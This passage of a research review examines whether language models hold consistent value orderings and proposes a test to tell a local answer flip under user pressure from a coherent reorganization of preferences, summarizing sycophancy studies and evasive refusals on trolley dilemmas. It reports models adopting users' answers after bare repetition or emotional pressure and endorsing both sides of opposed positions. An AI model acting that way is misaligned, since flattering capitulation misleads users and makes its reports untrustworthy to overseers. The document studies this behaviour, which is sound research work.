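An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so it may reflect that limit. In Chawla and colleagues' tests on artificial data generated from known orderings, the method recovered the orderings less well when there were five, when there were many similar ones, or when random choices dominated. The finding that some models need more than one ordering is more secure than any particular count.

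Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas follow one ordering, which ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The most common human ordering, with 59% of the weight, is similar. Another, with 26%, ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Averaging all the human answers would hide this minority view.

However, having several orderings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. Most of the models also had more than one ordering for city populations, which are a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that nobody has yet checked the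 orderings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on the moral dilemmas, while GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four. Yet with wording and presentation order held fixed, Gemma had the larger excess of transitivity violations on those dilemmas. So something other than a mixture of orderings must cause at least some of the violations, and unequal noise is one possible cause.

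### High accuracy and failed transitivity

These results and the high held-out accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported, which a later study also found in newer models, can both hold because that accuracy counts only the direction of each choice. Suppose a model picks $x$ over $y$ in 90% of samples, $y$ over $z$ in 90%, and $x$ over $z$ in 60%. The ranking $x$, $y$, $z$ scores 100% because it gets all three directions right, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick $x$ over $z$ in at least 90% of samples.

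Chawla and colleagues used a stricter measure for their own held-out pairs, the squared error in the predicted probabilities. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations, even though most of the models were fitted with several orderings there too.

The studies also used different material. Many pairs in Mazeika and colleagues' mixed list, such as the kayak and the asteroid, are so far apart that the choice between them is easy to predict. The Moral Machine items are all individual people who differ in a few characteristics. Mazeika and colleagues also tested some much larger models.

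A model can even pass both tests while using two opposite orderings. Suppose it answers from the ranking $x$, $y$, $z$ 70% of the time and from the exact reverse 30% of the time. Then it picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $x$ over $z$, each with probability 0.7. There is no cycle, strong stochastic transitivity holds, and one ranking predicts every majority choice. A model with one ordering that chooses at random 60% of the time would produce the same probabilities. Separate forced choices can't distinguish these two models, however many an experimenter collects, because each answer may come from a different ordering.

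### Seven moral principles and the effect of averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow one ordering or several when they make explicitly moral choices. It uses one-sentence descriptions of wrongful acts, each breaking one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, the model has to say whether it is worse for a boy to set traps that kill stray cats or for a US ambassador to joke in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

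Seven descriptions make 21 pairs. With six such groups, from most to least severe, five models and two presentation orders, there were 60 sets of choices. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all answering without any reasoning beforehand. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of estimating it from repeated samples, and they applied three tests to every set:

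- A single ordering predicts the more likely answer for every pair. This was true of 36 of the 60 sets.
- A single ordering predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90%. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- Some mixture of orderings reproduces the probabilities exactly. Thirteen sets passed.

If the direction of every choice were random, only about one set in 400 would pass the first test, so 36 is well above chance. But the third result appears to be evidence against the mixture theory.

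The first and third tests are not equally demanding, though. The first considers only directions, while the third requires the right probabilities. If a model always picks $x$ over $y$ and always picks $y$ over $z$, then every ordering in a mixture must put $x$ above $z$, so the model must always pick $x$ over $z$ as well. A model that does so only half the time passes the first test and fails the third. In general a mixture has to satisfy

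$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \leq 1$$

for every triple, and with seven options it has to meet further conditions too. Chawla and colleagues asked a more forgiving question, namely which of two imperfect descriptions comes closer. A mixture can predict better than one ordering and still not match the probabilities exactly.

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, while Wasson and colleagues analysed each order separately. When Wasson and colleagues then averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed the first and third tests. These four also appeared to share a moral hierarchy, with violations of physical care ranked worst and violations of loyalty least bad. But Gemini had not passed the mixture test on any individual set, and the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those from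 their individual sets.

Averaging a model's choices over both presentation orders can make it seem to follow several preference orderings when it follows none. If a model always picks the first option, its averaged choices are all 50–50, which an equal mixture of any ordering and its reverse reproduces perfectly.

Asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers, as advised, may produce a ranking that the model follows in neither order. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Many of these changes may be minor, since a ranking of seven changes if just two nearly tied neighbours trade places. Others were large, as in one of Grok's sets, where physical care went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Researchers who study pressure would do better to analyse each order separately as well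 as the average, and to check that a supposed reorganization appears in both orders.

A model that reasons before it answers may be more or less consistent than the study's results suggest. The grouping by severity also relies on human ratings, and Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models would agree with those ratings. This affects the rankings of principles, but not the tests of whether each set of choices has an ordering.

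### Changes in wording

A change in the question can also look like a change in values. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

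The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes only 14% of the time. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, it said yes every time, and when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% of the time. All four models were then above 90%, and the apparent difference had gone. GPT-4o's low score had come mostly from refusals and evasive replies, which made up 69% of its answers to the original wording. (One of the other models, GPT-4o mini, also said yes when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant, so its agreement isn't worth much.)

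The difference persisted in a related dilemma, where saving the five requires pushing someone off a footbridge. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing, however the prompt was worded. The reasoning models endorsed it more often when the prompt described the scenario, o3 43% of the time and o3-mini 71%, but o3's rate fell to 9% when it was asked whether pushing was permissible.

GPT-4o's answers changed even when the prompt and model version stayed the same. It said yes to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model. An experimenter who measured a baseline on the first date and tested an argument on the second could have mistaken this drop for persuasion. Running both conditions in the same session, in random order, would avoid the problem.

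Critics have raised a similar objection to the question Mazeika and colleagues used, which presents the two options as observations about the world. If one option says that a person recovers from a terminal illness and the other says that the model receives \$30, a model might treat these as two pieces of news and prefer the more surprising one, without supposing that the person dies if it takes the money. One critic reran the published code with each option stating both outcomes, so that taking the money explicitly meant that the person died. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini between people of different religions and nationalities became much weaker.

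Mantas Mazeika, the first author, replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline. He argued that if the question spells out the alternative, it describes different states, so one should expect different utilities. He also said that adding the words "who would otherwise die" had made little difference to the results. But he agreed that models do not have one utility function for all circumstances, and reported that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates between nationalities much closer to one to one.

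The reply defends the fitted utilities as a summary of answers to one particular question, but it doesn't support applying the exact numbers to another wording, let alone to a real decision. Before-and-after comparisons can keep the wording fixed, but an argument may still change what the model takes an option to imply. For example, news that an American has recovered from malaria may suggest an outbreak in the United States. A model that has just read about such an outbreak might rate the news differently while valuing American lives the same as before.

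### Pressure could select an ordering

If a model does use several orderings, an argument could change how often it uses each one without altering any of them. Suppose it has two, and the share of answers from the first goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The change in any choice is then

$$\Delta P(x \succ y) = (\pi' - \pi)\,\big[P_1(x \succ y) - P_2(x \succ y)\big]$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the choice probabilities under the two orderings.

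A model might protect the vulnerable in 70% of its answers and people of high status in the other 30%. Suppose a user then argues that a car should spare a surgeon rather than a child because the surgeon will save other lives, and the model switches to favouring high status in 70% of its answers. It would now also tend to favour an executive over a pregnant woman, a choice nobody had discussed. Its choices would have changed together in a consistent direction, and they might fit one ranking about as well as before. This would look like a coherent reorganization, even though the model was already using both orderings before the user's argument.

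The formula makes this possibility testable. Choices on which the two orderings agree should not change, and the others should change in proportion to how much the orderings disagree. With 50 items, a single number, $\pi' - \pi$, has to account for the changes in all 1,225 pairs. If it can't, the argument has altered at least one of the orderings or brought in another. The model may already have had that other ordering but used it too rarely for it to show up in the baseline.

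A simpler check is to ask the disputed question many times before the argument begins. Claude's first answer to Sanders was a single sample. If Claude would have supported the moratorium in three out of ten fresh conversations, his objection might only have made that answer more likely.

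## A test that separates a local flip from a reorganization, with a worked example

No study appears to have run the test proposed here. It combines separately published methods: the forced choices and fitted utilities of Mazeika and colleagues, the mixtures of orderings of Chawla and colleagues, the comparison of rankings before and after persuasion used in a study of models that act as judges, an economists' procedure for comparing two sets of choices, and controls from several persuasion experiments.

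The experimenter first measures how a model ranks a set of outcomes. A user then argues with the model about two of them, the *pressed pair*, and afterwards the experimenter asks about every pair again. Some other pairs are *connected* to the pressed one, meaning the argument also applies to them if the model takes it seriously. The rest are unrelated.

### Five explanations for a changed answer

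If the model now gives a different answer on the pressed pair, there are at least five possible explanations:

- *Added noise*: the model has the same ordering but follows it less reliably.
- *Override*: the model gives a new answer on the pressed pair and leaves everything else alone. This is the local flip.
- *Reweighting*: one property of the outcomes now counts for more relative to another, and all the choices follow the new weights. This is the clearest kind of coherent reorganization.
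- *Switch*: the model already had more than one ordering and now uses a different one more often.
- *Breakdown*: no ordering fits the new choices.

The explanations predict different results on five measures. The last is *held-out likelihood*. The experimenter fits each explanation to some of the new choices, then calculates how probable the fitted explanation makes the model's answers on the pairs left out.

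| | Pressed pair | Connected pairs | Unrelated pairs | Cycles | Highest held-out likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Closer to 50–50, same favourite | Closer to 50–50, same favourites | Closer to 50–50, same favourites | More in small samples, few in large ones | Old utilities on a smaller scale |
| Override | Reverses | No change | No change | Some, unless the pair were neighbours in the ranking | Old utilities |
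| Reweighting | Reverses | Reverse where the new weights require it | No change | No increase | Old properties with new weights |
| Switch | Reverses | Change where the old orderings disagree | Change where the old orderings disagree | Possible while the model still mixes orderings | Old orderings in new proportions |
| Breakdown | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Many, even in large samples | None of the above |

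The likelihood calculation should leave out the pressed pair, because a reversal there is consistent with every explanation except added noise. It should also hold out whole pairs, because if only some of the answers about a pair were held out, the rest would show which outcome the model favours. Chawla and colleagues randomly divided their pairs into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four, and the same procedure would work here.

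### Five budget plans

Suppose a city has to choose one of five budget plans, P to T. Each plan has two invented scores, one for how much it improves residents' welfare and one for how much money it saves. A plan's utility is its welfare score times the weight on welfare, plus its savings score times the weight on savings.

| Plan | Welfare | Savings | Utility when welfare has weight 1 and savings 2 | Utility when welfare has weight 2 and savings 1 |
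|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| S | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At first the model gives savings twice the weight of welfare, so its ordering is S, Q, R, P, T. A user then argues that a city shouldn't save money at the expense of people who need help, and presses the model to choose P over S. If this leads the model to swap the two weights, its ordering becomes P, R, S, Q, T.

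Five of the ten pairs have reversed. P now beats Q, R and S, and R now beats Q and S. The standard measure of how far two rankings agree is *Kendall's τ* (tau):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here it is $(5-5)/10 = 0$, which is also the average for two rankings drawn at random.

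The five reversals are linked, however. P beats S only if $4w > w + 3s$, where $w$ is the weight on welfare and $s$ the weight on savings, which simplifies to $w > s$. Whenever $w$ is greater than $s$, the other four reversals must happen too. (R overtakes Q once $w$ passes two thirds of $s$, and P overtakes Q once it passes three quarters of $s$.) So an experimenter who sees that P has beaten S can predict the other nine choices without knowing how much the weights have changed. A model that answered those nine at random would have a 1 in 512 chance of matching the prediction.

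Other changes leave different traces:

| What changes | New ordering | Pairs reversed | Kendall's τ | Cyclic triples, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | P, R, S, Q, T | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| P moves just above S | P, S, Q, R, T | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only P against S | None | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Only S against Q | Q, S, R, P, T | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only Q against R | S, R, Q, P, T | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

If only the choice between P and S reverses, the model prefers S to Q, Q to P, and P to S, which is a cycle. Replacing Q with R gives a second cycle. The 0.8 in that row comes from counting pairs, since the new choices don't form a ranking. Two cyclic triples out of ten is close to the 25% expected from coin flips, even though the model has changed only one answer. A single reversal would be hard to detect among 500 outcomes, so the experimenter should count cycles within a small group around the pressed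 pair.

Even there, the count of cyclic triples can be misleading. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified using triples as the unit only by simplicity and convenience. An alternative is to find the smallest number of answers whose reversal would remove every cycle. Here that number is one, because both cycles include the choice of P over S. If reversing a single answer removes all the new cycles, and that answer is the one the user pressed for, this is good evidence of an override.

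Counting inconsistencies cannot detect the override when the two plans are adjacent in the ranking. If the model changes only its choice between S and Q, for example, its choices still form a consistent ranking. But S saves as much money as Q and does more for welfare, so no positive weights could rank Q above S. Nor could they rank T above S, Q or R. Reweighting therefore cannot reverse any of these four choices. If one does reverse, the cause might be an override or noise, or the argument may have made the model consider a property that the experimenter left out, such as how easily the city could cancel the plan.

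A reversal between Q and R would be harder to interpret, because it produces no cycles and a small change in the weights could explain it. With weights of 0.7 on welfare and 1 on savings, R overtakes Q and the rest of the ranking stays the same. An experimenter who had pressed the model on that pair could not tell from the direction of its choices whether the model had overridden one answer or slightly changed its weights. So the pressed pair should have other outcomes ranked between its members, as P and S do.

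This has a drawback, because distant positions are probably harder to argue a model into. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for other positions. When the new position was at most two points away, the models moved 30 to 50% of the distance on average, but when it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24%. Points on a scale aren't the same as places in a ranking, but the tradeoff is likely to be similar.

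Moving P just above S while the other plans keep their order is a minimal revision of the kind Hansson's rule allows. It also counts as a coherent reorganization, because to keep its ranking consistent the model has changed two choices that nobody discussed. The choice between Q and R distinguishes this from reweighting, which would reverse that choice too.

### Probabilities and noise

Real models don't always make the same choice, so the test has to compare probabilities as well as directions. Suppose every plan's utility has a variance of 4. The Thurstonian formula then gives these probabilities for four of the choices:

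| Choice | Before the argument | Added noise | Override | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P over S | 14% | 30% | 86% | 86% |
| R over Q | 36% | 43% | 36% | 92% |
| S over Q | 64% | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| Q over T | 92% | 76% | 92% | 76% |

The noise column comes from halving both weights, which keeps the ordering but makes the model less reliable. The model would then choose P over S in 30% of its answers. An experimenter who asked only once after the argument would see what looked like a stance shift in 30% of conversations, even though the ordering hadn't changed.

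Reweighting can't reverse the model's preference for S over Q, but the strength of that preference still helps to identify reweighting. Noise weakens the preference, while a greater weight on welfare strengthens it. The preference between Q and T doesn't help, since both changes reduce it to 76%.

Suppose the experimenter holds out the choice between Q and R, and the model picks R in nine of ten answers. The probability of picking R each time is 0.92 under reweighting and 0.36 under an override. Together, the ten answers are about 550 times as probable under reweighting as under an override, so even one well-chosen pair can be strong evidence.

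Economists have a similar problem when they compare the choices of two groups of people. As *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* explains, some researchers argue that much of the apparent difference in how people weigh the properties of products is a difference in scale. If all of one person's weights are half the size of another's, both have the same priorities, and the first just chooses more randomly. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows for changes of both kinds. In the Thurstonian model, the scale is an extra factor $\lambda$:

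$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\lambda\,\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

In the example, added noise reduces $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, describe four steps for separating scale from preference, which would apply to a model's choices before and after an argument as follows:

1. Fit utilities separately to the choices before and after.
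2. Fit one set of utilities and one scale to all the choices together, and test whether this does about as well as the separate fits.
3. Keep one set of utilities but let the scale differ, and repeat the test.
4. Check whether the conclusions about each set of choices depend on which set has its scale fixed at 1.

If the second step succeeds, the experimenter has no evidence that the argument changed anything. If only the third succeeds, added noise is enough to explain the difference. If both fail, the model's preferences have changed in some other way, and they can compare the remaining explanations.

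The third step can succeed even if the model's preferences have completely broken down. When $\lambda$ is zero, every probability in the formula is one half, whatever the utilities are, so a model choosing at random could pass for one with the same ordering and more noise. Davis and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets in which one group had definite preferences and the other chose at random. An analyst could still conclude that both groups had the same preferences and differed only in scale. The experimenter should therefore check that the choices after the argument, taken alone, differ clearly from coin-flipping. More samples also help. If an ordering remains, cycles caused by noise will become rarer as the estimates improve, but cycles in the model's underlying preferences won't.

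A switch between orderings is the hardest case to separate from reweighting. Suppose that, before the argument, the model strictly followed the ordering S, Q, R, P, T in 80% of its answers and P, R, S, Q, T in the other 20%, and that the argument reverses these shares. The majority choices change exactly as they would under reweighting. But the probabilities of choosing P over S, P over Q, P over R, R over S, and R over Q all rise from 20% to 80%, while the other five choices stay at 100%. Under reweighting, the changes would vary more because some plans are further apart than others. Noise in both orderings would make this difference less clear.

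Five plans are enough to illustrate the method but probably too few for a real experiment. Sampling each pair ten times in each order takes 200 answers per conversation for five plans and 3,800 for twenty outcomes, still far fewer than 500 outcomes would need.

### Neutral conversations and bare repetition

A long conversation on any topic might change some of the model's choices, so comparing them before and after the argument isn't enough to show that the argument changed them. A separate copy of the model should therefore have a neutral conversation of equal length. Comparing two neutral runs also shows how much Kendall's τ varies by chance. If τ between them is only 0.9, a τ of 0.9 after an argument doesn't show that the argument had an effect.

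Length alone may not matter much. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested two models that read both text and images. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when the experimenters added a neutral paragraph in every round. It fell much more after a single persuasive paragraph of similar length. These questions were about facts, not preferences, but in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, unrelated software logs also had little effect on fitted utilities.

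*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) provides contrary evidence from a setting where one model tries to persuade another. The persuasion rate was 65.8% with the persuading model's written reasoning, 62.3% with meaningless filler of the same length, and 70.9% with a repeated statement of the conclusion. The paper concludes that much of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from length and repetition.

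The test also needs a conversation in which the user repeats the demand for P without giving any reason. If bare repetition moves a model's choices as much as the argument about welfare does, the content of the argument probably isn't the cause. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), plain repetition led eight models to adopt the user's answer 15.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% for emotional wording and 12.9% for fallacious arguments. Of the adoptions present in the final turn, 84% had first appeared immediately after the first push, so an experimenter should measure the other choices at that point as well as at the end, in case later repetition changes them further.

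### Separate copies and both orders

Unless each question is asked in a separate copy of the conversation, the model could adjust its later answers to fit earlier ones, which would make a local flip look like a reorganization.

Wang and Koch's results suggest how strong this effect could be. They told each model that it had previously given an answer it had not actually favoured. GPT-4o then chose that answer over its own in 90% of trials, compared with 29% when the prompt attributed it to "some people". The effect was weaker in newer models, which adopted the answer at rates between 12% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max.

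Each separate copy still contains what the model said during the argument. If it told the user "You're absolutely right", its later choices might follow from that concession instead of the user's reasons. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

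Across 2,973 conversations, this replacement raised scores by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shortened the conversations, so Li and colleagues repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores improved by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length. The tasks included programming, mathematics and summaries, so the size of the effect on value choices is unknown. But an experimenter could replace a model's concession in the same way, then ask the model to choose between Q and R. If it still picks R, the user's argument is enough to produce the change without the model's own words.

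Asking in both orders prevents another kind of false reversal. If the experimenter always listed P first, as option A, a growing habit of answering A would look like a growing preference for P. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options and then swapped the order. For time horizons of one to five years, models from several families made the same choice in both orders less than half of the time. The predicted changes should therefore appear in each order separately as well as in the average.

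### Unrelated domains and fixed predictions

The questions should include subjects that the argument doesn't bear on, such as holidays, jokes and matters of fact. If the model's choices on these subjects change as much as its choices between budget plans, a greater concern for welfare can't be the whole explanation. The model may have become noisier or more agreeable, or it may have switched to a preference ordering that differs in many areas.

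Models can also respond to pressure differently on different subjects. On moral dilemmas, Wang and Koch found that models moved less readily towards distant positions, but three of the four models they tested on factual questions showed no significant pattern of this kind. They used only 17 factual questions, compared with 78 dilemmas, so the contrast is tentative. It still suggests that a test should cover several unrelated subjects, since a model's factual answers might stay the same while its choices on every matter of taste changed.

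The experimenter should also record in advance which properties are relevant, how each outcome scores on them, and which choices should reverse, strengthen or stay the same. This rules out explanations fitted after the fact. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution when they chose the conversations for their length comparison before seeing its results.

The scores should come from the model. A separate copy could rate each plan's welfare and savings, and the experimenter could test whether those ratings predict held-out choices the model made before the argument. If welfare and savings can't predict the original ordering, a change in their weights is a poor explanation for the new one.

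### Counter-pressure

Another copy of the model should get the opposite argument, that the city must save money first. Under reweighting, even if savings came to count five times as much as welfare, the ordering would be S, Q, R, T, P, and the only reversal would be T over P. If the model instead moved towards P again, the cause would have to be something the two conversations share, such as a long discussion of public spending.

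The experimenter can also argue for the model's original answer after the model has changed it. Wang and Koch did this with models that had adopted false answers. GPT-4o kept the false answer in 26% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen-2.5 in 86%. Among the models with enough data, how Wang and Koch had induced the false answer made no significant difference to whether the model kept it.

A model that returns to S after hearing a good argument might have been persuaded twice, so the experimenter should also try counter-pressure that gives no reasons. If simply repeating the demand for S is enough to restore it, the model may just be agreeing with the latest demand. The experimenter should then ask about the other pairs again. If the model still prefers R to Q after returning to S, the reversal on the pressed pair is itself a local flip, and at least part of the reorganization remains.

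## What moves in conversation experiments, and whether connected answers follow

In most experiments on conversational pressure, researchers ask a model a question, push for a different answer, and record whether the model changes its answer. These experiments can't distinguish a change in one answer from a coherent reorganization of preferences, because the researchers don't ask about anything else. They can show which answers change easily and how quickly, which matters for interpreting the few experiments that also test other answers.

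### How often the pressed answer changes

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, eight models from eight developers answered 200 questions with extended reasoning switched off. Each conversation had four turns. The model first answered without hearing the user's view, and the user then pushed for a particular answer three times, more directly each time. The 13 versions of the push differed only in how they opened, for example with an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. Two other models labelled every reply. The main measure, *adoption*, is calculated over conversations in which the model's first reply did not endorse the user's answer, and is the share of these in which its last reply did.

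| Kind of question | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The kind of question mattered far more than the kind of pressure. Removing the question type from a statistical model of the results reduced the model's explanatory power about 54 times as much as removing the wording of the pressure.

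On the harder puzzles, most of the models that gave in to a wrong answer could not reliably solve the puzzle to begin with. Models adopted the wrong answer 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on those they couldn't. When allowed to reason at length, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of the harder puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer on them.

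The rows on policies and personal choices come closest to values, but both are hard to interpret. Adoption on policies ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the researchers attribute the resistance to training that discourages models from taking sides. A model that declines to take sides might have a firm preference ordering or none at all. On personal choices, a model can endorse someone's decision without preferring its outcome, just as a friend who thinks you should keep your job can still support your decision to leave it. The set also contains only five moral scenarios, too few to show much about moral views.

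One result suggests that some of these endorsements had little to do with the choice itself. When the user was joyful at first, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the personal choice in 85% of conversations after the first push. One turn later, when the user's mood had turned to despair, it endorsed the choice in only 30%. If the user had been despairing all along, the figure at that point was 72%. (A sudden change of mood may be a good reason for caution, since these questions concerned mental health. But it isn't a reason to rank the options differently in general.)

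Most changes come early. At least 92% of each model's adoptions on personal choices began with the first push. Unscripted conversations show a slower version of the same pattern. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that when people and language models talked freely, both changed their stances less often as the conversation went on, and from the 21st turn onward both usually kept the stance they had.

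The way a conversation is set up can affect a model's answers more than the user's arguments do. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether a model would agree with each of two opposed positions. When the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend, the model agreed 93% of the time on topics prone to sycophancy, often with both positions. The rate was 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. No preference ordering can rank each position above the other, so a model that endorses both is not reporting a preference between them. An experimenter who argued for only one position would have missed this.

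### Weak preferences flip first

Suppose that a user's push makes the option she favours more attractive by a fixed amount $b$, whatever the question. In the Thurstonian model, the probability that the language model keeps choosing $x$ when the user is pushing for $y$ becomes

$$P'(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y - b}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

To see what this does, set the denominator to 1 and let $b$ be 1 as well:

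| Utility of $x$ minus utility of $y$ | Chooses $x$ before the push | Chooses $x$ after it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 23% | −37 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | −34 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | −14 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | −2 |

The push is the same in every row, but it reverses the usual choice only in the first, where the two options were nearly tied. The utilities $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ haven't changed. A flip rate can therefore rise because the user pushes harder or because the questions include more near-ties, even when the model's preference ordering stays the same.

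A push of this kind acts only on the answer the user is asking for, so it produces a local flip. The flip may also not show up in the model's other choices, because two options with nearly equal utilities are often neighbours in the ranking, and reversing neighbours creates no preference cycles. The easiest stance shifts to produce are therefore the least useful for testing reorganization.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much near-ties matter. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short first-person accounts of an action and asked them to call each action wrong or acceptable. Each model first judged every account 21 times without pressure. The researchers then replayed the question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked again. A matched control omitted only the user's line, so the effect of the line is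 the difference between the two flip rates.

When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict, the flip rate rose about 40 percentage points more on close calls, where at least four of the 21 first answers had gone the other way, than on accounts where all 21 agreed. With a mild expression of doubt, the difference was about 37 points. Both figures pool ten of the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the confident opinion raised the flip rate by 92 points on its ten close calls and by 25.5 points across the whole set. Claude Opus 5 was the exception and didn't move even on close calls.

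The pattern also appears on factual questions. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, had seven models choose one of four answers to questions about medicine, economics and business, then suggested a fifth answer and asked whether the model wanted to switch. They had already asked each model every question 50 or 100 times to estimate its uncertainty. On economics, models switched in an average of 10.1% of cases when their repeated answers all agreed and 37.6% when they didn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. The difference was smaller for medical diagnosis, at 29.0% and 39.6%, and Olmo 3.1 32B showed almost no difference on two of the four sets of questions.

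Guo and colleagues call switching under full agreement "pure sycophancy" and treat switching under uncertainty as a second kind of conformity. They argue that if sycophancy were the only cause, uncertainty would not affect the switch rate. But a single push of constant size would move uncertain answers more than certain ones, as the table above shows, so the difference in rates can't establish two mechanisms. Because the rates differ, an experimenter does need to know how firm an answer was before interpreting its reversal.

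A smaller experiment suggests the same for moral reasoning. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model reasoning that kept to one ethical framework with reasoning that drifted between several. Persuasion changed the verdict in 68.3% of attempts in the first group and 88.3% in the second. Each group had only 60 attempts, made on 40 pieces of reasoning from two models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

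### Near-ties are not the whole explanation

For the three models that opinions moved most in Huang and Zhang's experiment, about half of the total effect still came from accounts that the model had judged the same way all 21 times. The effect on each of these accounts was smaller than on the others, but they made up between 175 and 223 of the 240 accounts. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average effect on these accounts was 17.5 points.

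Some of them may have been closer calls than they looked. A model that gives the other verdict 13% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving its usual verdict 21 times in a row. But this is unlikely to explain so much movement, and there is separate evidence that the push isn't constant.

That evidence comes from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), which studied 741 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different stages of training, from 30 families of training runs. In one of the study's moral accounts, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer, then added a user's opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral remark.

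Huang and Cai measured the effect of pressure on each account in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a flip to the probability of no flip. On this scale, a firm answer doesn't look insensitive to pressure merely because its chance of flipping starts near zero. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of a flip to 88%, but a 1% chance only to about 7%.

On this scale, pressure moved some accounts more than others, and a model's answers without pressure did not fully predict the differences. These differences were largely specific to the model's own training. For Tülu-3 8B, an open model, the researchers first predicted which accounts would be sensitive from answers given without pressure. Adding the pressure results of its own checkpoint from the preceding training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding those of a sibling model, trained from the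 same starting point by another route, removed only 19%.

In most of the model families Huang and Cai studied, the models already tended to yield before the later stages of training, which reward answers that people like and which many researchers blame for sycophancy. Those stages raised or lowered the amount of yielding and largely determined which accounts it affected.

To test for reorganization, researchers have to choose separately for each model which pair of options to argue about, because averages over other questions or related models poorly predict which preferences an argument can change.

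### The same flip rate can hide different behaviour

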